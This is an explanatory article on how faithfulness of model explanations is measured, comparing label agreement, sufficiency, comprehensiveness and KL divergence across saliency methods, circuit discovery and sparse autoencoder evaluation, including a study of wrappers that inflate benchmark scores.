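Agreement with the predicted label doesn't measure how much the model's probabilities change. Suppose a two-class model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 when it reads a whole review and 0.51 when it reads only the highlighted words. This counts as a success because the label is the same, although the highlights have lost most of the evidence. On another review, the probability falls only from 0.52 to 0.49, but this counts as a failure because the label changes.

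Sufficiency detects the first problem because it measures the fall in probability. But it tracks only one class, so it can miss changes among the others. SHAP-KL compares the probabilities of all classes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c), where p_c is the model's probability for class c on the full input and q_c is its probability on the reduced input. The third case in this table uses the probabilities from the film review example, with those of the two less likely classes swapped.

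| Case | Full input | Reduced input | Same label? | Sufficiency | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence collapses | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.51, 0.49 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.477 |
| A near-tie tips over | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| The runner-up changes | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.220 |

Like agreement with the predicted label, accuracy on the reduced input fails to detect a loss of confidence. The third change left the predicted label's probability at 0.60, so tracking the gold label's probability would reveal this change only if the model had misclassified the review.

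KL isn't always the better score. If a lender acts only on the label, a shift in the predicted probability of approval from 0.52 to 0.49 turns an approval into a refusal, even though the KL is small. An explanation that fails to reproduce that decision misses something important to the applicant.

### Circuits inside a network

The choice between a label and a full distribution matters more for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers often face this choice when the explanation consists of the network's internal parts, such as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to account for one behavior. To run a keep test on a circuit, the evaluator keeps its connections and replaces the signals on all the others, often with signals recorded while the network processed a different prompt.

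*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, trying to remove one connection at a time. It makes a removal permanent if the KL divergence from the full network's output rises by less than a set threshold.

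They also ran ACDC with scores based on the correct answer. In one prompt, John and Mary visit a store, and the network has to name the person Mary hands some milk to. The score is the network's logit (raw output) for "John" minus its logit for "Mary". A circuit can score higher than the full network. Some circuits reached differences above 15, compared with 3.55 for the circuit researchers had previously found by hand. Such a circuit performs the task well but misrepresents the network, like highlights that make a classifier more accurate than it is on full inputs.

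The next table shows how well three search methods recovered the connections in circuits found by hand. A score of 1 is perfect, and random sorting would get about 0.5.

| Search method | Score it used | Completing code documentation | Choosing a later year | Choosing the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC | Task score | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | KL | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
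| Subnetwork probing | Task score | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.707 |
| Head importance | KL | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| Head importance | Task score | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.836 |

Using KL made a large difference to ACDC on two tasks, but head importance did slightly better with the task score than with KL on all three. Conmy and colleagues call KL the least flawed score they tried. They also warn that circuits found by hand probably contain unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

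Another reason to use KL is that it can reveal components that make the network worse at the task. ACDC could not recover the known harmful components on the name task when it optimized the logit difference. It did find them with KL, though only at very small thresholds. A full account of the network has to include these components, just as an explanation of a misclassified review has to include the words that misled the classifier.

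Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, separate the two goals. For a circuit C in a network N, they define

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference in favor of the correct answer, and ∅ is the network with every component's signal replaced. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full network's logit difference, and one with f = 1.3 exceeds it. Their performance score averages f over many circuit sizes, and their distance score averages |1 − f|. A circuit at 1.3 therefore rates better than one at 0.9 on the performance score but worse on the distance score.

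The same search method had the best average on both scores. Two other methods, one of which explicitly optimizes for preserving the network's behavior, were competitive with it on distance but less so on performance. The distance score still uses only the correct answer and one alternative, so it can miss changes to other tokens. For this reason, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) measures KL as well as accuracy. It also reports how often the circuit and the original model choose the same answer.

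KL and agreement can rank circuits differently. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on four tasks. They measured KL on 100 prompts and agreement on another 100, counting how often each circuit gave the full network's answer, even when that answer was wrong. On one task they counted valid answers instead. Among circuits found by ACDC and three other methods, the circuit with the better KL had the lower agreement in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

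They regard these as cases where choosing by KL gave the worse circuit. But the circuits chosen this way trailed by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Gaps of that size could come from a few near-ties going the other way, or from differences between the two sets of prompts. Among circuits the researchers made by swapping components in and out of known ones, though, 333 of 2,879 reversals involved a gap of at least 5 points.

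### The same output by a different route

A sparse autoencoder explains one layer of a network by rewriting the layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. To test it, the evaluator replaces that activity with the reconstruction and runs the rest of the network. One common score is the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the token that comes next in the text. This score uses the actual next token as a gold label. Another option is to measure the KL divergence from the network's original output, which makes the model the reference.

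*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines a "loss recovered" score:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the original network's loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when the layer's activity is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, but a reconstruction that improves some predictions and damages others could also score 1. *C²R* (2026) notes that a score of 1 or more means the loss is no higher than the original's, and separately reports a KL score to measure how far the output has shifted.

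*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that zeroing a layer can do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the loss is 3 for the original network, 13 with the layer zeroed and 4 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction scores 0.9. But the rise in loss from 3 to 4 means that the probability of the real next token has typically fallen to about 37 per cent of its original value.

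Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders to minimize the KL divergence from the network's original output, instead of the usual training to reproduce a layer's activity. With the same number of active features, these autoencoders raised the network's loss less than 45 per cent as much as the usual kind. But the network's later layers behaved less like the original ones, and retraining from a different random start gave quite different features.

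They then added a penalty for differences in the later layers. This table compares the three kinds of autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

| Training target | Active features per token | Rise in loss | Later layers | Features after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own activity | 69.4 | 0.145 | Close to the original | Similar |
| KL from the original output | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much further from it | Quite different |
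| KL plus activity in later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | Close to the original | Similar |

The first two have almost the same loss on the real next token, so measuring against the gold label doesn't show that one of them sends the computation down a different path. KL wouldn't show this either, since a network can produce the same probabilities in more than one way. Braun and colleagues had to look at the later layers to find the difference.

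Later work also suggests that matching the output is not enough. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that a short final training stage that included KL closed 20 to 50 per cent of the loss gap, but had mixed effects on other measures of feature quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested partly random autoencoders. A version with only minimal adjustments to its dictionary came close to fully trained autoencoders on both loss and KL, and sometimes beat them.

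### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can greatly improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a classifier's ordinary predictions or explanations. They put the classifier in a wrapper containing a detector trained to tell whether a text is complete, contains only the highlights for some class, or has had those highlights removed.

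Complete texts go to the classifier as usual. If the detector finds only the highlights for a class, the wrapper gives that class a probability of 1. If it finds a text with those highlights removed, the wrapper gives the class a probability of 0.

In their example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words, the text becomes "I this movie. The" and the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper detects the damaged text and returns 0 instead of 0.4, which raises the score to 0.7, the highest possible for this prediction.

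On a dataset of film reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 while comprehensiveness rose for every explanation method.

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness without wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored better than any real method did without it. The average gain was 0.59 on the film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 and 0.20, partly because it had less room to improve. On the film reviews, the classifier's confidence already averaged 85.8 per cent when it was given only the highlights.

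Agreement is just as easy to inflate. With a perfect detector, agreement would be 100 per cent in a keep test and zero in a removal test, the best possible result in both. Using the gold label would hardly help, because in a two-class task with a 5 per cent error rate, accuracy on the reduced input would be 95 per cent in the keep test and 5 per cent in the removal test.

The wrapped model's confidence collapses without the highlighted words because of the detector, which has no effect on the answer to a complete text. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the model relies on those words when the text is complete. An important limitation of the trick is that it requires changing the model, so it can't help an explanation method win a comparison in which every method explains the same fixed model. The danger is greater when developers supply both the model and its explanations, as a company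 might in an audit.

Hsia and colleagues also found two ways of encoding the label that get the best possible scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator designed to expose such encodings. One of the EVAL-X metrics in their study is accuracy, which, like agreement, ignores confidence.

### When the reduced input is unfamiliar

The wrapper works because texts with missing words are easy to recognize. An ordinary model may also respond strangely to such texts without being designed to, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model has lost evidence it relied on.

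ROAR deals with this by retraining, but it needs new models for each explanation method, and those models can learn from the shape of the deleted area. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model only once, on inputs with random parts removed. Those parts don't depend on any explanation, so the model can't learn the label from where they are. The evaluator then tests every explanation method on this model and never removes more of an input than was removed during fine-tuning.

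Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and each test can delete at most 10 per cent of them, or 100 patches. If an explanation highlights 200 patches, the removal test deletes up to 100 of those, chosen at random, and the keep test deletes up to 100 of the other 800. Repeating the random choice gives an average score for each explanation.

However, this weakens the keep test. In this example the model still receives at least 700 patches outside the explanation, so it may give the same answer even if the highlighted patches could not support that answer alone.

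To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to copies of an existing explainer. Copies with more noise should be less faithful, so the correct order is known in advance. The researchers then measured how closely each metric's ranking matched that order. F-Fidelity consistently did better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The ordinary fidelity score sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known correct answers.

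This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect noise in an explanation, but weaker evidence that it can rank two good methods that make different kinds of mistakes. Fine-tuning may also change what the model relies on, so an evaluator should check that the original and fine-tuned models give the same answers on full inputs.

The formulas in *F-Fidelity* use the gold label, as do the ordinary fidelity scores it improves on, so the improvement comes from fine-tuning and limiting the deletions, not from the choice of reference. An evaluator could make the same changes and score the results against the predicted label.

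Unfamiliar signals cause similar problems inside a network. When Geng and colleagues replaced signals outside a circuit with zeros instead of signals from another prompt, the share of pairs in which the circuit with lower agreement had the better KL score rose from 18.0 to 41.2 per cent. They then selected 100 pairs that had shown this reversal on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the network's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of them, the circuit with higher agreement now had the better KL score, and this held on prompts that had not been used to choose which signals to restore.

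The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. Their result shows that unfamiliar signals can cause a reversal, but not how often they are the main cause.

### One reference, conflicting rankings

Even if evaluators all use the predicted label and the inputs cause no problems, they can rank explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity tests. Infidelity measures how well an attribution's scores predict changes in the output. In their example, it is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the fall in probability when that feature alone is removed.

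The example has four features, and the model gives its predicted class a probability of 1 when all four are present. (These probabilities are the paper's scores divided by 20, as the paper suggests.) Removing each feature on its own lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The keep and removal tests use the two highest-scoring features from each of three attributions.

| Attribution | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Features selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
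|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| S | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each attribution scores better on one test. Attribution I matches the effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But the features interact. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are present, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves give the predicted class a probability of only 0.05. Features 2 and 3 by themselves give it a higher probability, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers it the most.

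Agreement can't distinguish the three attributions. If there are only two classes, the predicted class's probability falls below 0.5 in every keep test and every removal test, so the label always changes. Using the gold label wouldn't help if the model's prediction is correct, because the two labels are then the same and every number in the table stays the same.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests give conflicting results because "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show, so neither test has to be wrong. For example, an attribution might be meant to predict the effect of small changes, while a rationale might be meant to contain enough evidence for the answer.

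Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found similar conflicts in practice. They compared four explanations of a classifier's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME came last on sufficiency but first when they measured how many of the top-ranked words they had to delete before the label changed. The method that measures the effect of deleting each word separately came first on sufficiency and last on the other test.

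To decide which faithfulness tests to trust, one study measured how often each rated an explanation from a real method above random importance scores. It used 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a simpler convolutional network. All six tests used the predicted label.

| Test | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability after deleting top words | 76.7% | 75.5% |
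| Sufficiency | Fall in probability when keeping only top words | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Whether probability rises as more important words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether importance matches the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to flip | How many top words must go before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Top word flips label | Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

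The last test probably does so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie, and a tie doesn't count as preferring the real method. The two tests that measure only whether the label changes had the lowest averages across the two classifiers, which suggests that the probabilities they leave out contain useful information.

These percentages are based on the assumption that a real method is more faithful than random scores. That is usually plausible, but integrated gradients, one of the methods used here, did no better than random under ROAR. The comparison may also favor some tests over others. One of the real methods scores each word by how far the probability of the predicted class falls when that word is deleted, which is almost exactly what comprehensiveness measures.
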